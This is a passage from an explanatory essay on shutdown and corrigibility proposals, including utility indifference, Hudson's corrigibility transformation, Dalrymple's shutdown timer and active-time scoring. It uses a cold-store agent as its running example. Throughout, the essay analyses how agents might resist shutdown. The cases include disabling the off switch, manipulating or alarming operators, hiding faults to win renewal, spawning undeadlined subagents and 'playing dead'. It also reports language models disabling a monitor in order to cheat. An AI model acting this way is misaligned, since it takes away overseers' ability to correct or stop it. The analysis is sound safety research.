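*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers compensation equal to the value the agent would expect once it has reached the state in which people can use the button. Such late compensation may leave the agent with a reason to avoid that state. Suppose the operators shut the agent down only after inspecting the store, and the agent loses 30 points by opening the door for an inspection. The compensation covers what the agent loses after the inspection but not those 30 points, so the agent would give up 20 points to keep the inspector out. The paper suggests compensating the agent with what it would have expected if it had avoided shutdown altogether.

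Armstrong and O'Rourke also point out that their payment is unstable, because an agent that deleted it would expect neither a gain nor a loss. They suggest cancelling slightly less than all of V(R′). In the cold store, the agent's response depends on how much is left uncancelled. If the payment leaves 1% of the 2,400 uncancelled, being stopped scores −48, so the agent resists, which scores −44. If it leaves 0.5%, being stopped scores −36 and the agent complies. With a 50% chance of shutdown, it would even buy the cooler, because the uncancelled amount makes the cooler worth 5.76 points to it and buying one takes away only 5. But the uncancelled amount grows with the length of the mandate, and with more than 40 hours left an agent without a cooler would resist again.

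The same paper also describes making the reward depend on an event that the agent cannot influence. In its example, a robot hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns rewards for serving drinks to people who wear them, so it gives everybody a wristband. The designers can fix this by rewarding the robot according to whether the customer would have had a wristband if it had always checked for ID. For a shutdown, the reward would depend on whether the operators would have pressed the button if the agent had followed some default routine. That removes any reason to influence the operators, but it also means that actually pressing the button doesn't change the reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the method is no use where people need actual control.

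### A stricter standard

Even an agent with no reason to tamper with the button may leave people too poorly informed to use it. Shutdown instructability, the standard that Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt set in *Human Control*, covers this as well. It has three parts:

- Obedience: the agent and any subagents shut down if a person asks, even in situations where the person would not normally ask.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the person asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect to be better off with the agent stopped.
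- Caution: shutting the agent down would not leave the person with an expected utility below zero, which stands for a neutral outcome.

An agent that meets all three conditions is guaranteed to leave the person with an expected utility of at least zero. Carey and Everitt include caution because an agent could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself so indispensable that even a vigilant person would never ask it to stop. An upkeep agent that is the only thing keeping a store cold is indispensable from the start, without having to plan it.

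Utility indifference meets only a weaker version of the standard, in which the agent obeys the requests that actually arise, and it does so only under four conditions. First, pursuing the normal task must keep the person vigilant. Second, pursuing it must never make obedience impossible. Third, a request and no request must both always be possible. Fourth, being off must be harmless whatever the agent has done. A cold store with no successor violates the fourth condition, and a pump program that ignores the switch violates the second.

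Causal indifference can meet the full standard, because the agent prepares for a request and so avoids building disobedient subagents. But Carey and Everitt still have to assume that the agent is cautious and keeps the person vigilant. They give an example in which causal indifference isn't enough. A person wants the agent shut down half the time and reliably asks for this unless manipulated, and the agent gains slightly from manipulating them. Under either kind of indifference, the agent manipulates the person and then obeys them. The person's expected utility is −1/4, whereas a shutdown would have given them zero. In the cold store, neither agent would spend 1 point on keeping an accurate temperature log for the operators, who need it to know when to step in.

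Carey and Everitt's own algorithm requires the agent to satisfy all three parts while it pursues its task. They acknowledge that vigilance and caution are defined by the person's true utility function, which is a problem because a designer who had that function could just tell the agent to maximise it. This objection is weaker for a narrow upkeep task. The owner of a cold store can probably say how warm the food may get, and for how long, without writing down everything they value.

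### The corrigibility transformation

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* also scores the agent as if nobody had stopped it, but it does not pay compensation when somebody does. It works on updates to an agent's goal, and treats a shutdown as one kind of update. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the agent a free way to refuse updates, so that each action comes in two versions, one that refuses and one that accepts.
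2. For each action, predict the long-run total under the original goal if the agent refuses.
3. Pay the agent that predicted total as soon as it chooses the action, whether it chose to refuse or to accept.
4. Add a small bonus, δ, if it chose to accept.

The agent cares only about the reward for its current choice. With a bonus of 1 point, its options in the cold store are:

| Action | Reward if it refuses shutdown | Reward if it accepts |
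|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | −24 | −23 |
| Disable the switch | −44 | −43 |
| Install the back-up cooler | −29 | −28 |

The agent does best by leaving the switch alone and accepting a shutdown. Disabling the switch would needlessly lose it 20 points, since it can refuse an order without that penalty, but refusing forfeits the bonus. The agent has no reason to provoke an order, because it gets the bonus for being willing to stop, whether or not anybody asks. It considers only its immediate reward, but that reward is a prediction about the whole mandate, so it still cools the store before a hot afternoon.

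Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that, until someone requests an update, the agent performs as well as it would have under the original goal. The proof covers any goal that doesn't include its own preservation. The performance result also assumes that an action has the same consequences whatever the agent's goal is. If the agent could block updates without a penalty, it would be indifferent between blocking them and leaving them alone, so designers have to attach at least a small penalty to tampering.

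Hudson calls a goal interruptible if it is corrigible and the chance of an update cutting an action short never changes which actions are best. A goal is non-consequentialist if the agent considers only its immediate reward, and that reward depends on the situation and the chosen action, not on what happens next. Hudson proves that all interruptible goals are non-consequentialist if, for every action, there is another whose chance of triggering an update is greater than the total difference between the two actions' results when no update occurs. In the cold store, for example, there might be a way to run the pump almost identically to any given setting while setting off a fault alarm that often leads to a shutdown.

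An ordinary deviation penalty is consequentialist because it is based on the resulting temperature. Under Hudson's condition, an agent with that penalty could not be interruptible in this sense. The designer would have to base the penalty on the temperature predicted when the agent sets the pump. But Hudson notes that a consequentialist goal can still be corrigible if updates take effect only between actions. For a controller that adjusts its pump once a minute, this would delay an update by at most a minute.

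To cover agents that the first agent builds, Hudson adds a penalty for creating any that lack the same property. The penalty is large enough to outweigh every possible gain. The proof assumes that the designer already knows which actions create such agents. In the cold store, someone would have to decide in advance whether a pump program counts as such an agent.

Hudson also tested the transformation on simple simulated agents. In one test, an agent had to cross a tile that sent a shutdown signal 90% of the time. The transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89% to 92% of runs, close to the maximum possible, while agents trained in four other ways did so in fewer than 10%. In another test, three language models were given coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them. When the models knew that they could disable the monitor, they did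 so 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1% of the time, although they still tried to cheat about as often. This shows that the models could follow a description of the goal, but not that training would instil it.

### Making the back-up part of the job

The transformation does not make the agent buy the cooler. Hudson suggests that designers can use the original goal to deal with the harm done by a shutdown, but a penalty for a warm store after the shutdown would have no effect, because the predictions assume that the agent refuses to stop.

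A penalty that applies while the agent is running would work. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for every hour in which no working back-up is ready. Buying the cooler lowers its score by 5 points but avoids a loss of up to 24 over the day, so the agent buys it. The designer could penalise a broken off switch or a missing temperature log in the same way. The penalty would also work with the compensation formula of Soares and colleagues, because an agent using that formula pursues its normal objective as if nobody will stop it. It suits a homeostatic objective particularly well, because the readiness of the back-up is one more variable to keep at a set point.

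The weakness is that the agent only has to pass the readiness check, even if the cooler doesn't work. If a sham cooler passed the check and lowered the agent's score by 2 points, the agent would install that instead. Soares and colleagues raise this objection to penalties in general, but the incentive is much smaller here. The agent would gain 3 points by cheating on the cooler, whereas without compensation it would gain 2,376 by staying on.

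## Does a time limit on the mandate remove the reason to resist?

Utility indifference compensates the agent for the upkeep it misses, while a time limit reduces how much it can miss. If nobody takes over after a shutdown, the cold-store agent loses 99 points for every hour left in its mandate. It therefore has much less reason to resist with an hour left than with a year left, and none once the mandate has ended.

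The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple has formalized this idea as what he calls a shutdown timer. It gives the agent a strong reason to be off by a set time, but does much less to make it obey an order to shut down before then.

### How the timer works

AI theorists usually assume that an agent collects reward indefinitely, under a fixed reward function and a constant discount rate. Alex Turner proved that, under those assumptions, the best policy for a randomly chosen reward function tends to avoid shutdown.

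A constant discount rate keeps an agent's plans consistent over time. If the rate instead varies with how far off a reward is, the agent can make a plan and later abandon it even though nothing has changed, and others can exploit this. Dalrymple points out that an agent with a clock can avoid the problem by attaching its weights to dates. For example, an agent that counts the temperature only until 6 p.m. on Friday gives Friday evening the same weight on Monday as on Thursday.

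His construction has two scoring periods. In the first, which runs until the deadline, the agent earns its ordinary reward for the task. The second can be as short as a single step, and the agent loses K points if it is not off by then. Nothing that happens after the second period affects the score.

To set K, let R be the gap between the worst and best totals that the agent could get in the first period. The designer makes K equal to κR, where κ is greater than 1. The argument then runs as follows:

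1. Suppose that some way of acting is certain to have the agent off by the deadline. Its total is at least the worst possible one, W.
2. Another way of acting leaves the agent running with probability q. Its expected total is at most W + R − qκR.
3. The second can match the first only if q is no more than 1/κ.

An optimal agent is therefore off by the deadline with probability at least 1 − 1/κ. In the cold store, the penalty ranges from 0 to 100 points an hour, so R is 2,400 for a 24-hour mandate. With κ = 100, the agent loses 240,000 points for running past the deadline, and it will accept at most a 1% chance of doing so.

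Step 1 assumes that shutdown can be made certain. If the most reliable method still fails with probability ε, the same reasoning gives a weaker limit of ε + 1/κ.

To choose its actions, the agent works backwards from the deadline, using what is called the finite-horizon Bellman equation:

V(s, t) = max over a of { r(s, a, t) + E[V(s′, t + 1)] }

V(s, t) is the most reward the agent can expect from state s at time t, r is the reward for taking action a, and s′ is the state that follows. At the deadline, V is 0 if the agent is off and −K if it is running. The usual infinite-horizon equation has no t and no final step to work back from.

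One hour before the deadline, cooling the store and then stopping is worth −1 to the cold-store agent, while stopping at once is worth −100. Two hours before, the figures are −2 and −200. At the same temperature, the best action is to cool the store when an hour is left and to shut down when no time is left. A learning algorithm therefore needs the clock reading as an input, as well as the temperature.

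The main difficulty with a shutdown button is that the agent may influence whether somebody presses it. The timer avoids this because the objective changes at a fixed time whatever the agent does. The agent could tamper with its own clock, but a wrong clock would probably make it miss the deadline and lose K points, so it has a reason to keep the clock accurate.

### A timer is not a button

Suppose the operators order a shutdown with h hours left, and nobody takes over. Complying scores −100h. Resisting scores −20 − h, because the agent loses 20 points for disabling the switch and then 1 point an hour. Resisting scores higher when more than 20/99 of an hour, or about 12 minutes, remains.

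| Time left | Score for complying | Score for resisting | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | −2,400 | −44 | Resists |
| 1 hour | −100 | −21 | Resists |
| 12 minutes | −20 | −20.2 | Complies |
| 5 minutes | −8.3 | −20.1 | Complies |

Tampering in advance stops being worthwhile a little sooner. If the agent could lower the chance of an order from 50% to 10%, as before, but lost 20 points by doing so, it would tamper only if more than about half an hour remained.

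The 12-minute limit depends on the simplification that an unattended store warms up at once. If the store instead warmed by 1 °C an hour, the limit would be a little over three hours. A competent successor, at 2 points an hour, would raise it to 20 hours.

The penalty for running late can also give the agent a small incentive to obey an order to stop early. If the agent needs the operators' switch to stop on time, disabling it risks missing the deadline. With 24 hours left and K at 240,000, a 1% chance of this would be enough to make the agent comply. But a capable agent could disable the operators' control of the switch and keep its own.

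Dalrymple accepts that a timer is a very limited form of corrigibility. A commenter on his proposal argues that it is hardly corrigibility at all, because the operators have no say once the agent is running. Dalrymple agrees that "bounded optimisation" may be a better name.

His own example is a robot that folds laundry and looks ahead only 10 minutes. If taking over the world needs at least a day, the robot has no reason to start. But suppose it could secure itself against shutdown in 2 minutes. That would use a fifth of its folding time, so it might be worthwhile if the robot thought the chance of an early shutdown was above 20%.

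The deadline limits how much an agent can gain by resisting. An agent with a year-long mandate to run the cold store would lose 867,240 points if somebody switched it off at the start, so it would give up 20 points to remove even a 0.0023% chance of that. With a 24-hour mandate, the chance would have to be about 0.84% to justify giving up the same 20 points. That threshold is still low, but the agent would ignore many remote threats to its operation.

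### Discounting

A designer who doesn't want a fixed deadline could instead give later hours less weight in the agent's objective. If the discount rate is constant, even an endless mandate is worth only a fixed number of undiscounted hours, which we can call the effective horizon.

If the cold-store agent discounts the future with an effective horizon of 24 hours, it gains 2,356 points by resisting, the same as with a deadline 24 hours away. With a deadline, the agent has less to lose by not resisting as each hour passes, and 10 minutes before the end it would lose 3.5 points by resisting. The discounting agent would still gain 2,356 points then, and the same a year later. The gain also doesn't shrink for an agent that always counts just the next 24 hours, because its horizon moves forward with the clock.

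To make the discounting agent comply, the designer would have to cut its effective horizon to 12 minutes. The weight it gave to future penalties would then halve about every 8 minutes, and a penalty an hour away would count for less than 1% of an immediate one. The agent could do little planning ahead, whereas an agent with a deadline 24 hours away can still plan for the whole period and give every hour full weight.

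### Doubt about the clock and the off state

An agent can never be sure what time it is, or that it has really shut down. The commenter who questioned whether the timer counts as corrigibility thinks this uncertainty would give the agent a reason to keep some control over the world after it appeared to have stopped. It might leave behind a program that checks whether the agent is off and shuts it down if it isn't. The definition of "off" would then have to exclude every such arrangement, while the agent searched for one the definition allowed.

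Dalrymple replies that an agent with a guaranteed way to stop doesn't need such insurance. He adds that this may require the stronger assumption that, for any action, there is another that has the same outside effects and also shuts the agent down. He admits that no real machine is perfectly reliable, if only because of cosmic rays. But he guesses that the remaining doubt would be too small to justify building a second agent, as long as designers don't set the penalty for running late too high.

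The commenter is not convinced that a time limit removes the reason to resist, because an agent that finishes its task with half a day to spare has no better use for that time than pursuing any small gains in expected score that remain.

The larger K is, the more reason the agent has to guard against failing to stop. If K is 240,000 points, a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to stop lowers the agent's expected score by 240 points, which is enough to justify some elaborate precautions. If K is 100 points, the same chance lowers it by 0.1. Dalrymple's general guarantee doesn't hold at the smaller penalty, since it requires K to exceed R, but the cold-store agent may not need that guarantee, because it can cool the store right up to the deadline and gains nothing from running afterwards.

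However, a small penalty works badly if the agent loses track of the time. Suppose the clock is damaged, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any point in the next two hours. With K at 240,000, the agent stops at once, which leaves the store unattended for an hour of its mandate on average. With K at 100, it carries on for about an hour, by which time there is roughly a 50% chance that it has overrun. Only the second agent fits another commenter's prediction that any doubt about the time will make such agents keep going in case the clock is wrong. Designers can probably do more by giving the agent a good clock than by adjusting K.

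Designers should also make the second scoring period longer than a single step. An agent that has missed a one-step deadline can lose nothing more, so it has no further reason to stop. Dalrymple allows the second period to be any length, so the designer could keep penalizing the agent until it is off.

### Helpers and trading partners with no deadline

The agent's deadline does not automatically apply to anything it builds. The agent's score does not depend on what happens next week, so it would choose a pump program with no end date over one that stopped on Friday if the first cooled the store slightly better.

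*Human Control* defines shutdown as requiring every subagent to stop too, which would help here. Under that definition, the agent would lose K points if the pump program was still running after the deadline. But it would also have to switch off any caretaker program it had left in charge of the store, so the operators would have to appoint the successor themselves.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, raised a related problem about trade. The laundry robot might build a long-lived agent to gather resources, and promise those resources to whoever helps with the folding in the next 10 minutes. The robot doesn't care about the distant future, but it can trade influence over it to those who do. A further comment extends this to groups of agents that all have deadlines, which might trade with one another and so pursue power over a much longer period than any of them cares about.

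Dalrymple added the trading problem to his list of caveats. In his view, the timer removes the new reasons to seek power that an unlimited horizon creates, but not the reasons that come from the task or the surroundings. He also gives the example of an agent rewarded for acting like a person, which may copy a person's long-term ambitions even if it has only a few minutes to run.

While everything works, the cold-store agent expects to lose only 24 points over the day, so no trade can be worth more than that to it. If the pump fails and the store settles at 9 °C, the expected loss rises to 600 points, and outside help could be worth up to that much. An operator who wants to discourage such trades could keep a spare pump.

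### Goals that ignore the limit

Dalrymple's result concerns the best possible agent for a given score. Training usually finds an agent that does well on the training examples but may have learned a different goal. He warns that this agent might pursue a goal with no time limit in situations unlike those in training.

An agent trained to do upkeep for a limited time may not learn the time limit. Suppose the simulator ends every training run after exactly 24 hours. "Keep the store at 4 °C until the deadline" and "keep the store at 4 °C" would earn the same reward throughout, so training would give the agent no reason to learn the first instead of the second. One commenter suggests numbering the training periods, showing the agent the number, making the reward negative after a certain period and letting the agent shut itself down. The two goals would then earn different rewards, but the agent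 might still follow the wrong one when it met an unfamiliar date or a faulty clock.

Dalrymple says exact dynamic programming, which calculates the best action for every state and time, would avoid the problem but is typically infeasible. He regards learned goals of this kind as the main obstacle to using the timer in practice.

### Upkeep continues after the deadline

Dalrymple notes that an agent with a time limit is useful only for tasks with a time limit, which excludes ongoing tasks such as keeping food cold.

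With a deadline, the agent also has no reason to leave things in good condition. It would not give up a single point on Friday afternoon to prevent a pump failure on Saturday. A designer could add a penalty for leaving the store or the equipment in poor condition at the deadline, but this can bring back the reason to resist. If the agent lost 50 points for a warm store at the deadline, and the store warmed as soon as the agent was shut down, the agent would disable the switch even with one minute left. A penalty is safer if it applies to things that don't depend on the agent still running, such as a worn part it should have replaced.

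Somebody therefore has to renew the mandate. A commenter proposes that an agent should pause by default after a set time, then either stop or continue with a new time limit after some deliberation. More dangerous agents would get shorter limits. Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture, a proposal for building AI systems safely, has a similar arrangement. Its top-level agents run for a matter of days, and people decide whether to redeploy them. The top-level agents hand most tasks to narrower agents with much tighter limits, and decide automatically whether to redeploy those.

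Renewal is safe only if the agent has no preference about whether it happens. Suppose the cold-store agent has 10 minutes left, and the operators order a shutdown that would also rule out renewal. If its score ends at the deadline, it complies. If it also counts the next day's temperatures, it resists, because resisting protects another 2,376 points. If it counts every later day, its horizon is unlimited even though each mandate lasts 24 hours. With an expected 90% chance of renewal every evening, it has an average of nine further days to protect, worth 21,384 points.

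Designers can accidentally train an agent to seek renewal of its mandate. Dalrymple accepts the proposal for renewable limits only if training doesn't pass credit from the agent that continues back to the agent that is deciding whether to pause. If it did, the earlier agent would learn to act in ways that lead to renewal, such as hiding a fault from the person who decides. Resetting the agent's score every day doesn't prevent this if training still rewards the agent for getting the next day's work.

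Renewal also takes up people's time. With a limit of 12 minutes, the operators would have to renew the mandate 120 times a day. They would soon automate this, and the agent would then run until somebody intervened, much as if it had no limit. Longer mandates would need renewing less often but would leave the agent more to protect. If the operators forgot to renew the mandate at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody noticed until 8 a.m. on Monday, the store would be unattended for 62 hours.

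OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, requires a similar limit, called a shutdown timer, for autonomous work. The model must stop incurring costs or side effects by a set time unless the user authorises it again. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the wider principle behind this rule dates from September 2025 and treats the model like a consultant who has agreed a scope of work with a client.

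OpenAI published a new version on 29 October 2026, but press accounts do not make clear whether every task still needs a timer. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the new version in which the model proposes limits of $4,000 and 24 hours before booking a business trip to London. It must not exceed either limit, even if doing so would serve the user's interests. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists clearer guidance on authorisation among the changes but does not mention the timer.

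The new version also covers some of what a timer leaves out. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi highlights a new section under which the model should support attempts to correct it or shut it down, and a note that it should not get round restrictions by delegating. These are instructions about behaviour, with no equivalent of K in an objective function, so Dalrymple's proof does not show that a model will follow them. Infobae reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully do so.

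## What if only the hours when the agent is running are scored?

A deadline limits how much upkeep the agent has left to protect. Active-time scoring leaves the mandate as long as it was but counts the temperature only while the agent is running. Each hour after a shutdown scores zero, whatever the temperature.

Scoring only the hours when the agent is running seems to address the cause of the problem directly. In the base case, complying scores −2,400 only because the objective penalizes the agent for a day it spends switched off. Few employers would penalize a worker for something that happened on his day off. Reinforcement learning also ordinarily stops counting rewards and penalties when a task ends. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines a terminal state as one that leads only back to itself, with a reward of 0 each time. A designer can therefore adopt active-time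 scoring without deciding to.

### Why zero is not neutral

Active-time scoring gives an agent zero for the hours it is off. Whether zero is a good score depends on what the agent would have scored by running. With a deviation penalty, zero is the highest possible score, the same as a running agent would get for holding the store at exactly 4 °C.

With 24 hours left, running scores −24, being off scores 0, and disabling the switch scores −44. The agent obeys a shutdown order, but it would also give up up to 24 points to get one. With the same chances of shutdown as before (50% for Leave, 10% for Prevent and 90% for Press), the expected scores are −12, −21.6 and −2.4, so the agent that used to choose Prevent now chooses Press.

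If the agent can reach its own switch, it turns itself off at once. If only the operators can, it has a reason to alarm them into shutting it down. Suppose they would do so after seeing the store at 8 °C for an hour. That hour adds 16 to the penalty and nothing afterwards counts, so the agent scores −16 instead of −24. But under the original penalty, which counts every hour, the day's total rises from 24 to 2,316. With a week left, the agent would even let the store reach 14 °C for an hour if the operators would not shut it down for less.

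*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* describes an agent that seeks its own shutdown as fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts down instead of working. That seems right when the agent can simply stop, but "fairly safe" is too generous when the agent has to spoil food to get the operators' attention.

### A bonus for running

A designer could offset the penalty with a bonus of b points for every hour the agent runs. Each hour is then worth b − 1.

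| Bonus per running hour | Score for running 24 hours | Score for being off | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −24 | 0 | Gives up as many as 24 points to be stopped |
| 0.5 | −12 | 0 | Gives up as many as 12 points to be stopped |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Has no preference |
| 1.5 | 12 | 0 | Resists if that loses it fewer than 12 points |
| 2 | 24 | 0 | Gives up 20 points to disable the switch |

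The agent seeks shutdown when b is below 1 and would rather keep running when b is above 1. Once b exceeds about 1.83, it disables the switch despite the 20-point loss for doing so.

This bonus also has to be set precisely, but it is easier to get right than the fixed payoff for shutting down, because it has to match only the agent's own hourly penalty, not the harm to an unattended store. Any error adds up over the mandate, though. If tampering loses the agent 20 points, the error has to stay below 0.83 points an hour over a one-day mandate to keep tampering from being worthwhile, below 0.12 over a week and below about 0.002 over a year.

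The agent's own penalty changes too. If the pump fails and the store settles at 9 °C, each hour scores 1 − 25 = −24, and the agent would give up as many as 576 points to be switched off. If there is a 50% chance of such a failure, it would give up as many as 288 points to wire the switch to trip when the pump fails. An agent with the compensation formula would give up the same amount, but it would only be managing the news, whereas this agent actually escapes the penalties.

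The designer also cannot set the bonus equal to each hour's penalty. Every running hour would then score zero, whether the store is at 5 °C or 9 °C, and the agent would have no reason to cool it.

Rewarding improvement avoids this problem only while the temperature is steady. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) makes the reward proportional to the fall in the drive, as Yoshida and colleagues do. If the drive is the squared deviation, the agent earns nothing per hour while the store's temperature is steady, so running and being off score the same without any bonus. An agent whose pump is about to fail would lose 24 points as the squared deviation rose from 1 to 25, so it would prefer to be off before that happens. An agent that has just found the store at 14 °C can earn 99 points by cooling it to 5 °C, so it would disable the switch to finish cooling.

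### The same reversal in theory

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a general version of this result. They studied AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, and a simpler version that already knows how its surroundings work. For both, death means the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions.

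Some of AIXI's hypotheses assign the possible next observations probabilities that add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. They prove that an agent maximising its expected reward then behaves exactly as if death led to a permanent state with a reward of 0, even though nobody specified that reward.

An action that leads to certain death has a value of 0, because no rewards follow it. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids death whenever another action has a nonzero value, because that value must be positive. If every reward is negative, every way of surviving has a negative value, so the agent takes the fatal action. With rewards between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome, but subtracting 1 from every reward makes it the best.

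Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change an agent's behaviour, but it can here because the constant applies only to the steps when the agent is running. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an agent can get 1 point a step safely, or 2 points a step with a 50% chance each time that everything ends before it gets them. If the first step has a weight of 1/2 and each later step counts half as much as the one before, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If we subtract 3 from every reward, playing safe is worth −2 and taking the risk is worth −1/3, so the risk becomes the better choice.

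Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the reversal as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself without limit. They add that such an agent would itself be a risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem. One reason, as the cold store shows, is that the agent may well be able to frighten the operators before it is competent enough to reach its switch.

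They also found that AIXI grows more and more confident of surviving, because only its own death could be evidence that its surroundings are deadly, and it cannot learn from that. This confidence covers only the actions it actually takes, so a controller that has run for years may still consider shutdown. AIXI can go on believing that jumping off a cliff would kill it, and an agent with negative rewards needs only one such belief to have a reason to seek shutdown.

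Wyeth and Hutter dispute the link between the missing probability and death because they know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, for example by judging each plan by its worst continuation. If the lowest reward is 0, this gives the same result as treating the missing probability as death. If rewards can be negative, the worst continuation is a long run of bad rewards, so the missing probability no longer looks like an escape. They concede that ignorance does not itself justify such pessimism. Their objection concerns how to interpret AIXI and does little to help the cold store, where the designer has chosen zero as the score for being off.

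### The same reversal in training

People who train ordinary learning systems have run into this problem by accident. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports it in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert. In the methods the paper examines, a second network scores how expert-like each step looks, and a formula converts that score into a reward. One common formula never gives a negative reward, and another never gives a positive one. The end of the task implicitly gets a reward of zero.

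With the positive formula, agents can collect more reward by circling near the expert's path than by finishing the task. With the negative one, they tend to end the episode early. To isolate the effect, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the judging network with an untrained one that gave the same output at every step. A simulated hopping robot still reached about a third of the expert's score, though it had learned only from a constant reward for each step it stayed upright.

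Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) call the two effects survival bias and termination bias in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. Termination bias can pass unnoticed when the only way to end the episode is to finish the task, because the designer then wants the agent to hurry to the end. They therefore also used tasks with a wrong exit, a way to end the episode without finishing the task. In one, the agent should open a red door and then a blue one, but the episode ends when the blue door opens, even if the red one is still shut. Agents with negative rewards settled on poor strategies in these tasks. In the cold store example, provoking a shutdown is a wrong exit of the same kind.

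A reward learned from people's judgements can contain such a bias that nobody chose. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers a model that learns from people's comparisons between pieces of behaviour. Adding a constant to every value the model learns does not change how well it fits the comparisons, so the data do not determine the constant. When tasks vary in length, the constant can make ending a task desirable or undesirable. In the cold store, this would amount to training the agent without knowing b.

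*DERAIL* (2020) offers a minimal test for biased algorithms. An agent can move between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm that is biased towards ending early does well in the negative version and badly in the positive one, so running both exposes the bias.

The problem also affects systems that learn from being stopped. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated moon lander under a supervisor who could trigger an emergency stop. In one test they attached no penalty to the stop, so the lander should have kept its original behaviour. But the software treated each stop as the end of the task, after which the lander could earn no more reward. The lander learned to avoid stops, and its rate of successful landings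 fell sharply.

### Carrying the score past the stop

Pronovost and colleagues fix this by separating the end of the recording from the end of the task. The run still finishes at the stop, but the learning algorithm adds its estimate of what the agent would have gone on to earn. For a stop, the learning target changes from

−1 to −1 + γV(s′)

where γ is the discount factor and V(s′) is the estimated value of carrying on from the state the agent had reached. The −1 is there because they want the lander to avoid whatever led to the stop. A designer who wants an agent to tolerate shutdown would have to remove it, since an agent can also avoid stops by hiding its faults.

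Without the −1 or discounting, a cold-store agent with no bonus would receive −24 whether it ran or stopped, which is utility indifference again. The balance adjusts to a failing pump, but the agent still does not prepare for a stop.

Kostrikov and colleagues instead learn a separate reward for the terminal state, which in effect assigns a value to being off. Jena and colleagues object that this may not distinguish between different ways of ending. In the cold store, the same value would apply whether the operators chose the stop or the agent provoked it.

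### Averaging over the hours worked

Another fix is to score the average penalty per running hour instead of the total. The average is the standard measure for tasks that never end, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) adapts it to tasks that do end. At a steady 1 point an hour, the cold-store agent averages 1 whether it runs for a day or a year, so it has no reason to accept a higher penalty to lengthen or shorten its run. The designer also doesn't need to set a bonus.

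But this works only while every hour is alike. Suppose the agent has run for 24 hours at 1 point an hour and expects a 12-hour heatwave, during which the best it can do is 9 points an hour. If it keeps running, its average rises from 1 to (24 + 108)/36, or about 3.67. It therefore has an incentive to leave the store without a controller during the heatwave, when the store most needs one, even if leaving adds a penalty of up to 64 points.

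A bad past has the opposite effect. After a day with a failed pump, the agent's average is 25. Once somebody has mended the pump, another day at 1 point an hour would bring the average down to 13. If the operators order a shutdown at that point, the agent disables the switch, because even with the extra 20 points its average would fall to 13.4. The agent therefore resists shutdown when it has just performed badly and the operators may have good reason to stop it.

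Counting only the hours after the order would remove the influence of the past. But if the agent stopped at once, there would be no hours to average, and the calculation would divide zero by zero. These problems don't arise in a task that never ends, because a 12-hour heatwave doesn't change an endless average. They come from comparing runs of different lengths, which POST rules out.

### Nobody is scored for the store

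Under all these versions, an unattended store can sit at 14 °C without affecting the score. The agent has no reason of its own to leave the store in good condition, so the design fails test 7.

The agent may still care whether the back-up cooler is installed, because the operators may hesitate to stop the agent while the store depends on it. Suppose installing the cooler would raise the chance of a shutdown from 50% to 90%. For an agent with no bonus, that increase is worth 9.6 points, so it gives up 5 points to install the cooler. An agent with a bonus of 2 would give up as many as 9.6 points to keep the cooler out, so that the store continues to depend on it.

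The off switch follows the same pattern. With a 50% chance of a shutdown order, a working switch is worth 12 points to the agent with no bonus, so that agent would repair a broken one. The agent with a bonus of 2 would give up as many as 12 points to break the switch. The bonus therefore determines the result of test 4 as well as tests 2 and 3, and an agent with no bonus also fails test 6 if it can switch itself off.

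This objective does no better on tests 1 and 5. Once the agent has stopped, what its helpers do doesn't affect its score, so it has no reason to stop them or to make them obedient. It also has no reason to prefer a real shutdown to a standby mode that the meter records as off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* calls it "playing dead" when an agent enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. The paper shows that an arbitrarily small change to an agent's surroundings can create such a state and make a previously safe agent unsafe.

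The designer could try the readiness penalty of 1 point an hour that worked with utility indifference. If the agent gets no bonus and can switch itself off, it does so to avoid the penalty, since being off scores 0 and running with a new cooler scores −29. With a bonus of 2, the agent buys the cooler. It can then gain 24 points from the rest of the day, so it disables the switch to avoid losing them.

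## Can an agent compare only futures in which it runs equally long?

Active-time scoring goes wrong when the agent compares a short run with a long one. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes agents that never make this comparison. He calls each possible course of an agent's life up to its shutdown a trajectory, and he wants agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

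1. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

A cold-store agent of this kind would prefer a 24-hour run at 5 °C to one at 9 °C. But it would have no preference between a 24-hour run and a 12-hour run, whatever their temperatures.

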